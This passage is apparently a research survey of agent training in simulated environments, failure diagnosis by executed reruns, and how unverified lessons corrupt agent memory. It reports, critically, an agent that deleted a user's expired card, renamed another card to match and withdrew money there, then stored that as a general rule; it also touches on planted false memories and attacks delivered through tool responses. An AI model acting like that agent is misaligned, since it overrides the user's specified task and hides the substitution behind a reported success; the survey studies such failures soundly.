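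A second kind of evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on office tasks involving a single app. One version of the model practised in the real OfficeBench environment. For the other, o4-mini wrote the environment's responses and judged whether each attempt succeeded. Both versions then attempted the benchmark's harder tasks, which involve two or three apps.

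| Training | Two-app tasks | Three-app tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Plus practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Plus practice in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulator did better, but apparently by only two or three tasks on each test set, since the percentages fit sets of about 51 and 55 tasks. It was ahead throughout training on the three-app tasks, so the result does not depend on a lucky final score. Another training run could still give a different ranking.

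#### Why might simulated practice do better?

Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave more useful feedback than the real environment. In their one example, the real environment returned a short, fixed error message, while the simulator explained that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The agent then changed its plan and completed the task.

This is plausible, but the simulator's prompt also contained data about the task. If the lunch break was in that data, the simulator gave the agent a hint that the real tool would not have given. If it was not, the agent learned to satisfy a made-up rule. Hints can help training, and the agent improved on tests in the real environment, where error messages were short. But a failure record based on the simulated run would describe an error message that the real tool never returns.

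The survey by Li and colleagues offers another explanation, that simulators provide a more consistent signal than noisy real environments. That may be true of live websites, but it fits OfficeBench poorly because OfficeBench used fixed error messages.

The reward could also explain the difference. Both versions used GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task. In simplified form, it gives attempt i the following score:

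Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) ÷ std(r)

Here rᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation across the group. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model has nothing to learn from. Helpful error messages would produce more groups with both successes and failures, but so would a judge that accepted some failed attempts. The experiment changed both the messages and the judge, so it cannot separate their effects. A better test would add explanations to the real environment's error messages and keep that environment's success check.

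### Steadying a simulator with real trajectories

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe DreamGym, a system that bases its simulator on real trajectories. They first fine-tuned a small model on real runs and written explanations of why each action led to the next state. While the agent trains, the simulator receives the task, the history and the agent's action. It retrieves the most similar past steps from a store, reasons about what should happen, and writes the next state and reward. The store starts with real data and grows as the system adds simulated steps.

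DreamGym also creates new tasks. It looks for tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, using the variance of the rewards:

V = (1/n) Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²

In this formula, n is the number of attempts and r̄ is the average reward. V is highest when half the attempts succeed. The system then writes harder variations of those tasks.

The researchers tested three agent models with two reinforcement learning methods, so each benchmark has six results. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, a household game; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and WebArena-Lite, which has working copies of several kinds of website.

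| Benchmark | 80,000 real steps | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 59.9–68.1% | 58.1–68.3% | 63.9–75.0% |
| ALFWorld | 47.0–81.1% | 40.5–72.7% | 49.1–82.4% |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.8–7.3% | 9.1–14.5% | 9.7–13.9% |

On WebShop and ALFWorld, practice in the simulator alone did worse than real practice in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 8.8 percentage points. Simulator practice plus a short period of real practice did better than the full 80,000 real steps in 9 of 12. This is the best evidence here for using a simulator to prepare agents for a real environment.

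Agents trained in the simulator did better than agents trained on real websites in every comparison on WebArena-Lite, but the real-website training had technical problems. The team could run only four servers for it, some runs did not execute properly, and the benchmark's checker misjudged some tasks. These problems are common with real environments and are a good practical reason to simulate. They also mean the result does not show that agents learn better from simulated websites than from working ones.

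Even "simulator only" training in DreamGym needed real data, because the simulator learned from 3,600 to 5,200 real trajectories per benchmark. Once these have been collected, the agent can practise as often as needed without further access to the real environment.

Chen and colleagues argue that practice does not have to be perfectly realistic if it is varied and informative and gets cause and effect right. They removed parts of DreamGym one at a time to see which ones mattered.

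| Version | WebShop | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGym | 63.9% | 13.3% |
| Without retrieved experience | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| Without new tasks | 57.3% | 7.3% |
| Without reasoning | 55.8% | 7.3% |

Retrieval helped, but the new tasks helped more. Without them, agents trained in the simulator did no better than agents trained in the real environment on WebArena-Lite, and did worse on WebShop. Part of DreamGym's advantage therefore comes from choosing good tasks. The agents in the real environments did not get these extra tasks, so the main comparison does not isolate the contribution of the simulated responses.

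The paper also proves that practice in a simulator will improve an agent's real performance if the gain in simulation is large enough. The guarantee subtracts a penalty for the simulator's errors:

2 × [ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P ÷ (1 − γ)²]

Here ε_R is the largest error in any reward, and ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. R_max is the highest possible reward, and γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for success, an ε_P of 0.01 adds 3.6 to the penalty, which is more than the reward for success. Because the formula uses the worst error, one badly simulated failure can remove the guarantee even if every other response is perfect. Training may still work in practice, as DreamGym's results show, but the proof guarantees little when rare errors occur.

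### How simulated runs drift from reality

A simulator's mistakes can grow over a run because its earlier responses become part of its prompt. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) inserted a made-up fact into a predicted state. The false fact persisted when the model used each prediction as the starting point for the next. Its effect faded when the model predicted all the changes in one pass and ordinary code applied them. But that method needs the whole sequence of actions in advance, and an agent in training usually chooses its next action after reading the last response.

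Drift also occurs when an agent reaches situations that the simulator has no examples for. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how well simulated runs hold up in reality. They trained simulators on tens of thousands of real trajectories produced by GPT-4o, let various agents act inside them, and replayed the same actions in the real environments. Their consistency ratio is:

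CR = success rate on replay ÷ success rate when the agent acts in the real environment

A ratio of 1 means plans made in the simulator succeed as often as direct attempts. With a simulator based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ratio averaged 0.96, 0.91 and 0.92 in three text environments with fixed rules, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the simulator had to predict search results. Starting the simulator from real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1, so a small amount of real information can prevent a lot of drift.

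Some errors were much larger than the averages suggest. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, GPT-4o-mini completed every task in the simulator, but only 69% of its runs worked on replay. GPT-4o's success rate fell much less, from 100% to 97%. One likely reason is that the simulator had learned from GPT-4o's behaviour, and the weaker agent tried things that GPT-4o would not. This is a concern because weaker agents are usually the ones that need training. Stronger agents such as GPT-5 had no such drop in TextWorld.

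Simulators can also make agents fail at tasks they would otherwise have completed. In WebShop, agents completed 30% of tasks on average in the real environment and 22% in the simulator, so some of the simulated failures probably would not have happened in the real environment. The replay test does not identify these failures because it measures only whether a run succeeds, and a run can succeed even if several responses along the way were wrong.

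Real examples make simulators much more accurate where the examples apply. Without real examples, general-purpose models predicted the exact next state in ALFWorld 35–65% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the trained simulators. DreamGym retrieves examples for a similar purpose, but as its store grows, it could eventually return the simulator's own earlier mistakes as examples. Another remedy in the survey is to keep the environment's state in a database and turn each tool call into a query. The simulator then cannot lose a file or a customer record, but somebody still has to specify what each call does.

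### Why failures are harder to simulate

Models can often predict a failure when they have the code and the current state. Given both, six of the seven models tested on EnvSimBench's 20 failed calls wrote exactly the right error response 80–95% of the time. Most simulators have to guess at the code and the state.

A model is more likely to guess a tool's response correctly when the call succeeds. If an agent creates a ticket called "Printer broken", the response mostly repeats the request. But an upload to that ticket may fail because the agent lacks permission, storage is full or another user has locked a file. The tool description and the history may not include these details, so several responses can look equally reasonable.

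Simulators may also be trained on too few realistic failures. For WebArena, DreamGym's developers collected successful runs from leading agents, then added runs from another strong agent and from one that acted at random. Random actions produce plenty of errors, but not necessarily the ones an agent makes when trying to complete a task. Liu and colleagues found a more extreme effect when they trained a small simulator only on calls that changed something. For calls that failed or changed nothing, it got every response wrong, often reporting success.

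Prompts can also narrow the range of failures. Simia's OfficeBench prompt tells the simulator to reject calls with the wrong app, the wrong action name or missing parameters, which are errors that are easy to recognise from the tool description. The prompt has no such rules for a full disk or a revoked permission, so the simulator may leave these failures out or make up their details.

Partial failures are even harder to simulate. All 20 failed calls in EnvSimBench left the state unchanged, but real calls can fail after doing some of the work. Suppose an issue tracker saves an uploaded file but times out before confirming it. If the agent tries again, the ticket will contain two copies. A simulator that treats the timeout as a complete failure would show one copy after the second attempt, and the failure record would include advice to repeat the upload without first checking the ticket.

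## Guessing why an agent failed

Even when an agent fails with real tools and the log is complete, the reason for the failure is still a guess, because a cause is a claim about a run that never took place. "The upload failed because the file was over 25 MB" means that a smaller file would have gone through if everything else had stayed the same. As a formula, the effect of a suspected cause is:

effect = P(success | without the cause) − P(success | nothing changed)

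A failed trajectory shows what happened once, but not what would have happened without the suspected cause. Whoever writes the diagnosis has to infer that from general knowledge. This is easy when the agent receives a specific response, such as "file too large, limit 25 MB", and much harder when it receives only "upload failed".

If models misdiagnose failures even when they can read the full log, a cause that a model invented without any run deserves even less trust, because there is no log to check it against.

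### Reflections about the wrong task

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines old logs of Reflexion, a design in which an agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. In these logs, an agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo makes up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld.

The researchers were looking for what they call memory confabulation: a false account of the task that the agent stores and keeps acting on, although each new attempt begins with the correct task description. The word comes from psychology, where it refers to people mistaking something they imagined for something they observed. To count cases automatically, the researchers used a simple definition. A reflection rₜ on task τ is confabulated if it does not mention the task's target object:

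obj(τ) ∉ rₜ

This test is crude. If the target object is a mug, it counts "I should have gone to the desk lamp first" as confabulated, even though that might be a correct diagnosis. It also passes a reflection that names the mug but blames the wrong action, a kind of mistake that Dixit and colleagues acknowledge it misses.

They also measured how often an agent repeats itself, using the Reflection Repetition Rate:

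RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) ÷ (all reflections − 1)

Two reflections count as near copies if they score at least 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of text similarity. Suppose an agent's five reflections consist of two different texts in the order A, A, B, B, A. Three of the four reflections after the first repeat an earlier text, so the rate is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call an agent's reflections on a task "frozen" if the rate is 0.5 or more. The rate measures repetition, not error, so an agent that keeps repeating a correct diagnosis it cannot act on would also score high.

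The agent needed at least one reflection on 50 of the 134 tasks, and on 16 of those its reflections were frozen. None of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent had clearly replaced the task with another one, so this case is not an artifact of the crude definition. In other cases it remembered the destination and changed only the object.

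Tasks with frozen reflections took 7.6 trials on average, compared with 1.5 for the others, and the correlation between repetition and the number of trials was 0.81. Some of that correlation is automatic, because an agent that keeps failing writes more reflections, and each new one has more earlier texts it could match.

### Pass/fail feedback and unit tests

Dixit and colleagues attribute the false diagnoses to poor feedback. After a failed ALFWorld attempt, the agent learns only that it failed. In HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the agent sees which unit test its code failed. The researchers compared four benchmarks using existing Reflexion logs.

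| Benchmark | Kind of task | Feedback | Cases counted as frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | Pass/fail | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| WebShop | Online shopping | Pass/fail | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| HotpotQA | Multi-step questions | Pass/fail | 46 of 100 (46%) |
| HumanEval | Programming | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The HotpotQA figure does not belong in this comparison because it counts questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts, whether or not its reflections were repetitive. The benchmarks also differ in many ways besides their feedback. Unit tests did not always help. On one HumanEval problem, the agent wrote in all nine reflections that its code failed to update the bounds of a search, but it never worked out which input caused an endless loop.

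A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the evidence. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) comes closer to this by testing a system that had three rounds to repair its work. When the system had no trace of earlier work to consult, it was slightly less accurate if it wrote a diagnosis before each repair (90.5%) than if it skipped the diagnosis (91.6%). When it had a trace that included working code and a graded verdict, accuracy rose to 94.5% with diagnosis and 92.8% without. According to the paper, the trace stopped the model from using repair rounds on wrong hypotheses.

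Dixit and colleagues' remedy uses ordinary code to find the failed steps. Their program scans the trajectory for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and actions the agent kept repeating. It adds these to the reflection prompt along with the task description, and the model then explains each failure and writes a new plan. On the 16 tasks with frozen reflections, 134 of 156 new reflections (86%) named the right object, up from 0%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks.

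The improvement to 86% is easy to overrate. The new prompt puts the task on its own line and tells the model to name the exact objects, so a reflection can pass the test if the model just copies that line. The program also supplies only the error, not its cause. If putting a mug in the coffee machine produces "Nothing happens", the model still has to guess whether the agent isn't holding the mug or is standing somewhere else.

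A similar program for HumanEval gave the model the failed check and the type of error. All 18 new reflections mentioned the error type, but the agent still solved only two of the four problems. Average repetition fell from 0.59 to 0.44 only because the agent solved two problems on its first attempt and wrote no reflections about them. On the other two, repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

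### Problems with the baseline

Solving three of 16 tasks is an improvement only if the agent solved fewer before, and the paper's figures for that conflict. According to its results table, the agent originally solved 0 of 16. But the same table lists between 2 and 14 original "trials-to-solve" for each task, and 12 of the 16 entries are within the ten-trial limit that applied to the other methods. According to the text, two of the tasks also took seven and eight trials with memory, which implies that the agent solved them.

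The entries add up to exactly 121, the total number of reflections, so they may be counts of reflections. That would not make the zero correct. An agent that failed all 15 attempts should have written 14 or 15 reflections, and only the task with the mug and the coffee machine has that many. On most of the others, the agent probably stopped because it had succeeded. Shinn and colleagues reported 130 successes on 134 ALFWorld tasks, and if these logs come from a similar run, very few tasks can have remained unsolved.

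This matters for the paper's main claim because, if the original agent did solve most of the 16 tasks, the remedy solved fewer than the method it was meant to improve. Memory may even have helped. On ten of the tasks, the agent apparently succeeded within ten trials in the original run but failed every trial when the researchers wiped its memory before each attempt. The counts of objects named in reflections do not depend on resolving this conflict.

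Only two tasks provide direct evidence that the reflections did harm. The agent took seven trials on one and eight on the other with memory, then solved both on the first attempt without it. Dixit and colleagues, who tested only Reflexion, warn that the shared rules in ExpeL could spread such mistakes to other tasks.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, though the agent still solved only two of the 16 tasks. Naming the wrong object may therefore be mostly a weakness of the older model.

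Agents can also settle on a wrong diagnosis while remembering the task. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that had to make something from a blank paper and red paint, and had found a recipe with the instruction to mix them. When its commands failed, it concluded that it was using the wrong name for the paper or the wrong verb. It went back to an earlier point, kept that reflection and tried again. Over the episode, it tried 39 ways of referring to the paper and never used the mix command. Its reflections mentioned the paper, so checking whether they mentioned the right object would not have revealed the problem.

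### Finding the step that mattered

A diagnosis usually includes a claim about where the run went wrong. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can find the decisive step in a failed run, meaning the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that strong models had low accuracy on the exact step, and that the benchmark's answers were themselves judgements people made by reading the runs.

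*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids that problem by creating failures at known steps. Its developers replay a successful run exactly up to some point, inject an error and let the agent continue. If the run then fails, they know which step caused the failure. They collected 12,326 failed trajectories from 26 benchmarks.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave three models 311 of these trajectories, all from a household text game and each with 30 steps and one injected error. GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. That is far better than picking a step at random, but a system that stored these diagnoses would record the wrong step more than 40% of the time.

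A model could find the injected errors without understanding the failure. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scored each step from its words, without seeing the task or the other steps, and it found the error in all 311 trajectories. The agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the injected error in all but one of the trajectories, and models fine-tuned on the benchmark's answers learned to rely on this. These models scored 99.7–100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in reasoning for the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 4 and 9 points, so they had relied on this shortcut far less.

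Word-based classifiers had more trouble locating failures that agents produced on their own. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes these natural failures with injected ones, a classifier that saw only the words of the current turn located 65.7% of the injected failures and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the injected failures and 54.5% of the natural ones. All the coding failures were injected, so differences between tasks may explain part of the gap. Still, a diagnostic model trained on injected errors may learn to recognise how those errors are worded.

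Finding the right step is also of limited use without the right explanation. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents were significantly more likely to avoid repeating a failure if they had noticed, located and correctly diagnosed it. Agents that located the failure without diagnosing it correctly avoided it less often, though this is only a correlation.

### Testing a cause by running it

The alternative to reading a log is an executed counterfactual, which means restoring the agent to a point before the failure, changing one thing and letting it continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that any claim that something in an agent's history caused its failure should rest on this kind of test or on a method that such tests have validated.

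They argue that a label based on a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. For example, an earlier study of systems with several agents identified failures to verify work as a common problem, but also found them frequently in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into a similar problem with a collection of attacks on agents. About 85% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through a response from an online service, but about 85% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses.

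To apply the test to the failed upload of a 40 MB PDF, a developer would restore the agent to the moment before the upload and run it from there 20 times with the original file and 20 times with a compressed one. The results below are invented to show how to read the test.

| | If the tracker has a 25 MB limit | If the server was briefly down |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 0 of 20 succeed | 20 of 20 succeed |
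| Compressed file | 20 of 20 succeed | 20 of 20 succeed |
| Estimated effect of file size | 1 | 0 |

If the developer's copy of the tracker also reproduced the outage, both files would fail every time and the estimated effect would still be 0.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp focus mainly on changes to what the agent has read. A developer who suspects that a false note in memory caused a failure could rerun the agent from the same point with the note corrected, or with a harmless note of the same length in its place. The harmless note helps separate the effect of the false content from the effect of extra text in the prompt. The researchers also suggest attributing the same words to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent, and inserting an error into a history that had none.

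#### Why the unchanged runs are necessary

Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, so a failure can disappear by chance. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures from multi-agent systems. When they ran the tasks again, the same failure came back 68% of the time. When they replayed the system's recorded responses up to a chosen step and ran it live from there, the failure came back 81% of the time. Both figures come from a model on its least random setting.

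Restarting a task with general feedback repaired at most 6.9% of the failures within three attempts. A single targeted change at a suspicious step repaired 20.2%, which still left about four in five failures unrepaired.

*MASIF* (2026) restored multi-agent systems to a point just before a faulty step, then either let them continue unchanged or replaced the step with a correction by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In four of seven setups, the corrections rescued substantially more failed runs than continuing unchanged did. In a setup for mathematics problems, however, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded with nothing changed, and the corrections had no clear additional benefit. Someone who tested only the corrected runs would have credited the corrections with successes that didn't depend on them.

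#### REFLECT

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reruns to improve the diagnosis itself. A model first proposes which step went wrong and why, and the method then replays the run with a patch written for that diagnosis. If the patched run succeeds, the method compares it with the failed run and uses the difference to refine the diagnosis. On four benchmarks, *REFLECT* located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same diagnosing model, with the largest gains on runs with structured tool calls.

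For the failed upload, a patch might tell the agent to compress the file first. Even if the agent usually failed without the patch, the message may have helped only by making it more careful. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin and colleagues addressed this by also trying placebo messages and patches at the wrong step. They did not report how faithfully the replay reproduced the original run.

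#### Whether the restored state is the same

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment shows how a replay can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued with a fixed policy instead of a language model. The saved files were identical, but the continuation differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 cases when it was 20%.

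The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence that decided when tools would fail. Five copies of each snapshot always matched, so comparing copies would not have revealed the mistake. Saving that position removed all the differences.

None of the differences changed the final result, because the policy retried failed calls until they worked. The result might have changed for an agent that gave up or changed its plan after an error. Exact replay may also be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. When the researchers sent such a model identical requests with the same random seed, they could compare four pairs of responses, and none matched. A developer who can't replay runs exactly has to run each version many times and compare success rates.

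### Current models against real restarts

Shen and colleagues used restarts to check the diagnoses of recent models. They took 47 failed runs by an agent that was fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified, restored the agent at many points in each run, and let it continue repeatedly. This gave an estimate of the chance of success after each step t:

V(hₜ) = P(success | the agent continues from history hₜ)

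The loss at a step is the chance of success just before it minus the chance just after it:

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

The decisive step is the one where the agent's chance of success falls the most. A failed run ends with a chance of zero, so the falls across all the steps, minus any rises, add up to the chance the agent had at the start.

In one run, the agent was working on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. At step 6 it searched the code and focused on the wrong class. Of the continuations started before that step, 9 of 32 succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started after it. If the step had made no difference, a drop at least this large would occur about once in 1,000 tries. The result is somewhat less striking because the researchers were looking for the largest drop. The search changed no files and would have looked harmless in the log.

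Four models then read the failed runs and marked the first mistake in each. They also read ten successful runs that were not labeled as successful.

| Model | Named the decisive step | No measured loss at the step it chose | Found a mistake in a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 47 | 21 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
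| o3 | 0 of 47 | 26 of 34 | 3 of 10 |

A software engineer who marked 30 of the failed runs identified the decisive step in two of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified it in one. Reading the log seems a poor way for both people and models to find this step, although one person is a small sample.

The counts of decisive steps make the models look worse than they are. The models had to find the first mistake, which is not always the most damaging one, and a successful run can contain a real mistake that the agent later corrects. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for even half of the loss. Shen and colleagues' own procedure is also imprecise. In simulated repeats, it picked the same exact step only 28% of the time.

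The stronger evidence is that no loss was measured at about two-thirds of the chosen steps. With as few as 16 continuations on each side, the comparison could have missed small losses but should usually have caught large ones. An agent that learned a lesson from one of these diagnoses would often be avoiding something that had done little or no harm.

The models also tended to pick the wrong kind of step. They marked a code edit as the decisive step 31% of the time, but only 6% of the decisive steps were edits. In most of them the agent was reading something. In 35 of the 47 runs the decisive step came no later than the first edit, so the agent had usually formed the wrong idea before it edited the code.

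Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at a point chosen from their measurements would raise success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. They estimated that restarting where a model had marked the first mistake would lower success by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the models would also interrupt runs that were going to succeed. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on.

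This kind of measurement requires a lot of computation. Each failure took about 331 continuations, and roughly a quarter of the trajectories could not be replayed exactly. Some failures also can't be traced to a stable point. *Before the Fall* replayed 25 natural failures of smaller models in office and shop tasks and found where the failure set in for 13 of them. Another five failed from the beginning, and seven gave unstable results.

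An invented failure has no earlier state to restore. Before testing its cause, someone has to recreate the situation in the real environment and see whether the error happens.

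## What unchecked lessons do in memory

Testing a suspected cause takes reruns, which a developer can skip by putting the lesson straight into memory. The clearest measurement of the effect comes from PREPING, a system Choi and colleagues built to fill an agent's memory before its first user arrives. They ran it with and without the step that selects which practice runs may produce lessons.

### Practice with and without a filter

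PREPING uses the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as proposer, solver and validator. The proposer makes up tasks from the tool documentation and notes on earlier practice, and the solver attempts them with the real tools. The validator reads the trajectory and gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility (whether the available tools and data made the task possible) and one for completion. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's memory M changes like this:

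Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, τₜ, vₜ) if the task was feasible; otherwise Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ

Here xₜ is the task, τₜ is the trajectory, vₜ is the validator's verdict, and U is the step that turns a run into short written lessons. U works like ACE's Reflector and Curator. A failed run can still enter memory if the task was feasible, so some lessons are about failures. On AppWorld, only tasks with a score of 5 count as feasible. Rejected tasks go into separate notes that only the proposer reads, which helps it avoid similar tasks later.

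The system practised on 100 made-up tasks, and the agent then attempted the 168 tasks in AppWorld's standard test. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Documentation only, nothing executed | 72.8% |
| Practice tasks without a filter | 47.8% |
| Practice tasks with the validator | 78.2% |
| Full PREPING | 83.7% |

With memory built from unfiltered practice, the agent completed about 37 fewer of the 168 tasks than it did with no memory. When Choi and colleagues added only the validator, it rejected 26% of the practice tasks. If the unfiltered version had a similar share of infeasible tasks, they made up about a quarter of the material, and that was enough to make a useful memory harmful.

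Besides filtering, the validator gives the lesson-writing step a label showing whether the solver succeeded. This label seems to matter much less than the filtering, since removing it from the full system lowered the score by only 1.8 points, to 81.9%. The rest of the full system's advantage comes from giving the proposer a history of earlier practice and a list of facts about the environment, which make the tasks more varied and more often possible.

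For the documentation-only memory, Choi and colleagues turned tool descriptions into made-up records of actions and outputs, then drew lessons from those records in the usual way. This version is the closest to inventing failures, although the records were not specifically about failures. The average AppWorld score rose by only 1.6 points, and the result varied by about 5 points between runs.

The large harm in this experiment therefore came from unfiltered tasks that the solver had really executed, even though real tool responses are better evidence than made-up ones. One likely explanation is that lessons from documentation mostly repeat what the agent can look up anyway. An impossible task, however, pushes the solver to improvise, and the improvisation then enters memory backed by real tool responses. Choi and colleagues did not test a memory full of invented failures, so the small effect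 of documentation does not show that such a memory would be harmless.

Unfiltered practice can also help. On the basic tasks in BFCL v3, a function-calling benchmark, it raised the score from 43.7% to 59.5%. Adding the validator raised the score only to 62.0%. The validator rejected just 9% of the practice tasks there, partly because the researchers accepted any feasibility score of 2 or more.

### The renamed payment card

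Choi and colleagues read an unfiltered memory by hand and found an example of how the damage happens. The proposer had made up a task to withdraw $100 from a Venmo balance to the user's Wells Fargo card. The card had expired, and the payment app refused the withdrawal. The agent deleted the expired card, renamed the user's MasterCard "Wells Fargo" and withdrew the money to that card, and the app reported success.

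The system then wrote a general rule that when a task names a resource that exists but is invalid, the agent should check whether it can delete that resource, then rename a valid one to match.

Most of the underlying failure record is true. The situation and the error are real, the stated cause (an expired card) is correct, and the repair led to a successful withdrawal. But the agent changed the task by sending the money to a different card from the one the user had specified. Someone who checked the record only by rerunning the repair would see it work.

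The rule also applies far beyond payments. An agent following it might find that last week's sales report is damaged and rename an older report as last week's.

A good validator would reject the original task as infeasible because the only Wells Fargo card had expired. To test PREPING's validator, Choi and colleagues had 12 people judge 100 AppWorld trajectories, with three people judging each one blind. Measured against their consensus, the validator had 92.3% precision and 88.9% recall on feasibility. These percentages are consistent with the validator accepting 52 trajectories, including 4 that people judged infeasible, and rejecting 6 of the 54 that people judged feasible. Whenever the validator marked a feasible task as completed, people agreed.

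About half of the audited tasks were feasible. The proposer makes fewer impossible tasks in normal use, so the share of bad runs that slip through is probably lower than 4 in 52. But the audit covers only feasibility and completion, and a feasible, completed task can still produce a lesson that gives the wrong cause, like the reflection about the desk lamp.

Execution and filtering offer some protection against bad source material. Full PREPING still scored 78.8% on the standard test with irrelevant documentation from another benchmark added, although its results varied much more between runs.

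### How agents copy what they remember

A bad record has a large effect partly because, when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this experience-following.

The researchers studied three agents, mostly running GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer questions about patient records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each agent's memory contains earlier tasks and its answers to them, not written lessons. The researchers compared four policies for choosing what to add to memory.

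| What enters memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they kept a small, fixed memory, although the difference on network attacks was negligible. Filtering with a language model helped a great deal on patient records, but the driving agent still did worse than with the fixed memory, so the quality of the filter evidently matters as much as having one.

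The same was true of deletion. Xiong and colleagues tried removing records that had often led to poor results. When a language model judged those results, accuracy on a network-attack task fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. When they judged the results against the correct answers instead, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%.

To separate the effect of errors from the effect of having more records, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same examples as before but replaced the stored answers with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. For the agent that stored everything, the gap between the corrected and original versions kept growing as it completed more tasks. Only the stored answers differed, so errors in them must account for the gap. Adding noise to a fixed memory also made performance drop within 500 tasks.

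#### Errors can spread without taking over

Copying does not have to make an agent steadily worse until it fails at everything. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose an agent reads one earlier run before each task. It makes a mistake 80% of the time after reading a wrong run and 10% of the time after reading a correct one. If every run enters memory, the share of wrong runs, e, settles where:

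e = 0.8e + 0.1(1 − e)

This gives e = 1/3, so the agent ends up wrong a third of the time, compared with a tenth if its memory were perfect. If a filter keeps out 90% of wrong runs and lets all the correct ones through, the error rate settles at about 11%. An imperfect filter can therefore remove most of the extra mistakes.

#### Following a memory despite the evidence

Agents also imitate memories that do not fit the task. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) looked at 76 programming tasks that an agent without memory had solved in all three attempts. Manual inspection of runs with five memory systems found 115 failures in which a memory had visibly shaped the mistake. The agents tended to treat a remembered solution as the answer instead of reassessing it. Most often, they applied an old fix to the wrong component or at the wrong stage of the work, so a lesson that was correct in its original context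 could still cause a failure. Least often, they kept following a memory after seeing evidence against it.

A false memory can be hard to diagnose even after it has caused a mistake. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of a model that answers questions about conversations and images. Distorted facts raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with harmless edits, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. When asked to diagnose the problem without feedback on its answer, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to how it had answered, because the record seemed to support the answer. A developer who relies on the agent to report bad memories would miss many of them.

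### How an error outlives its source

A wrong lesson can also return after it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes error reproduction, in which a stored rule shapes a run and a model later derives the same mistake from that run.

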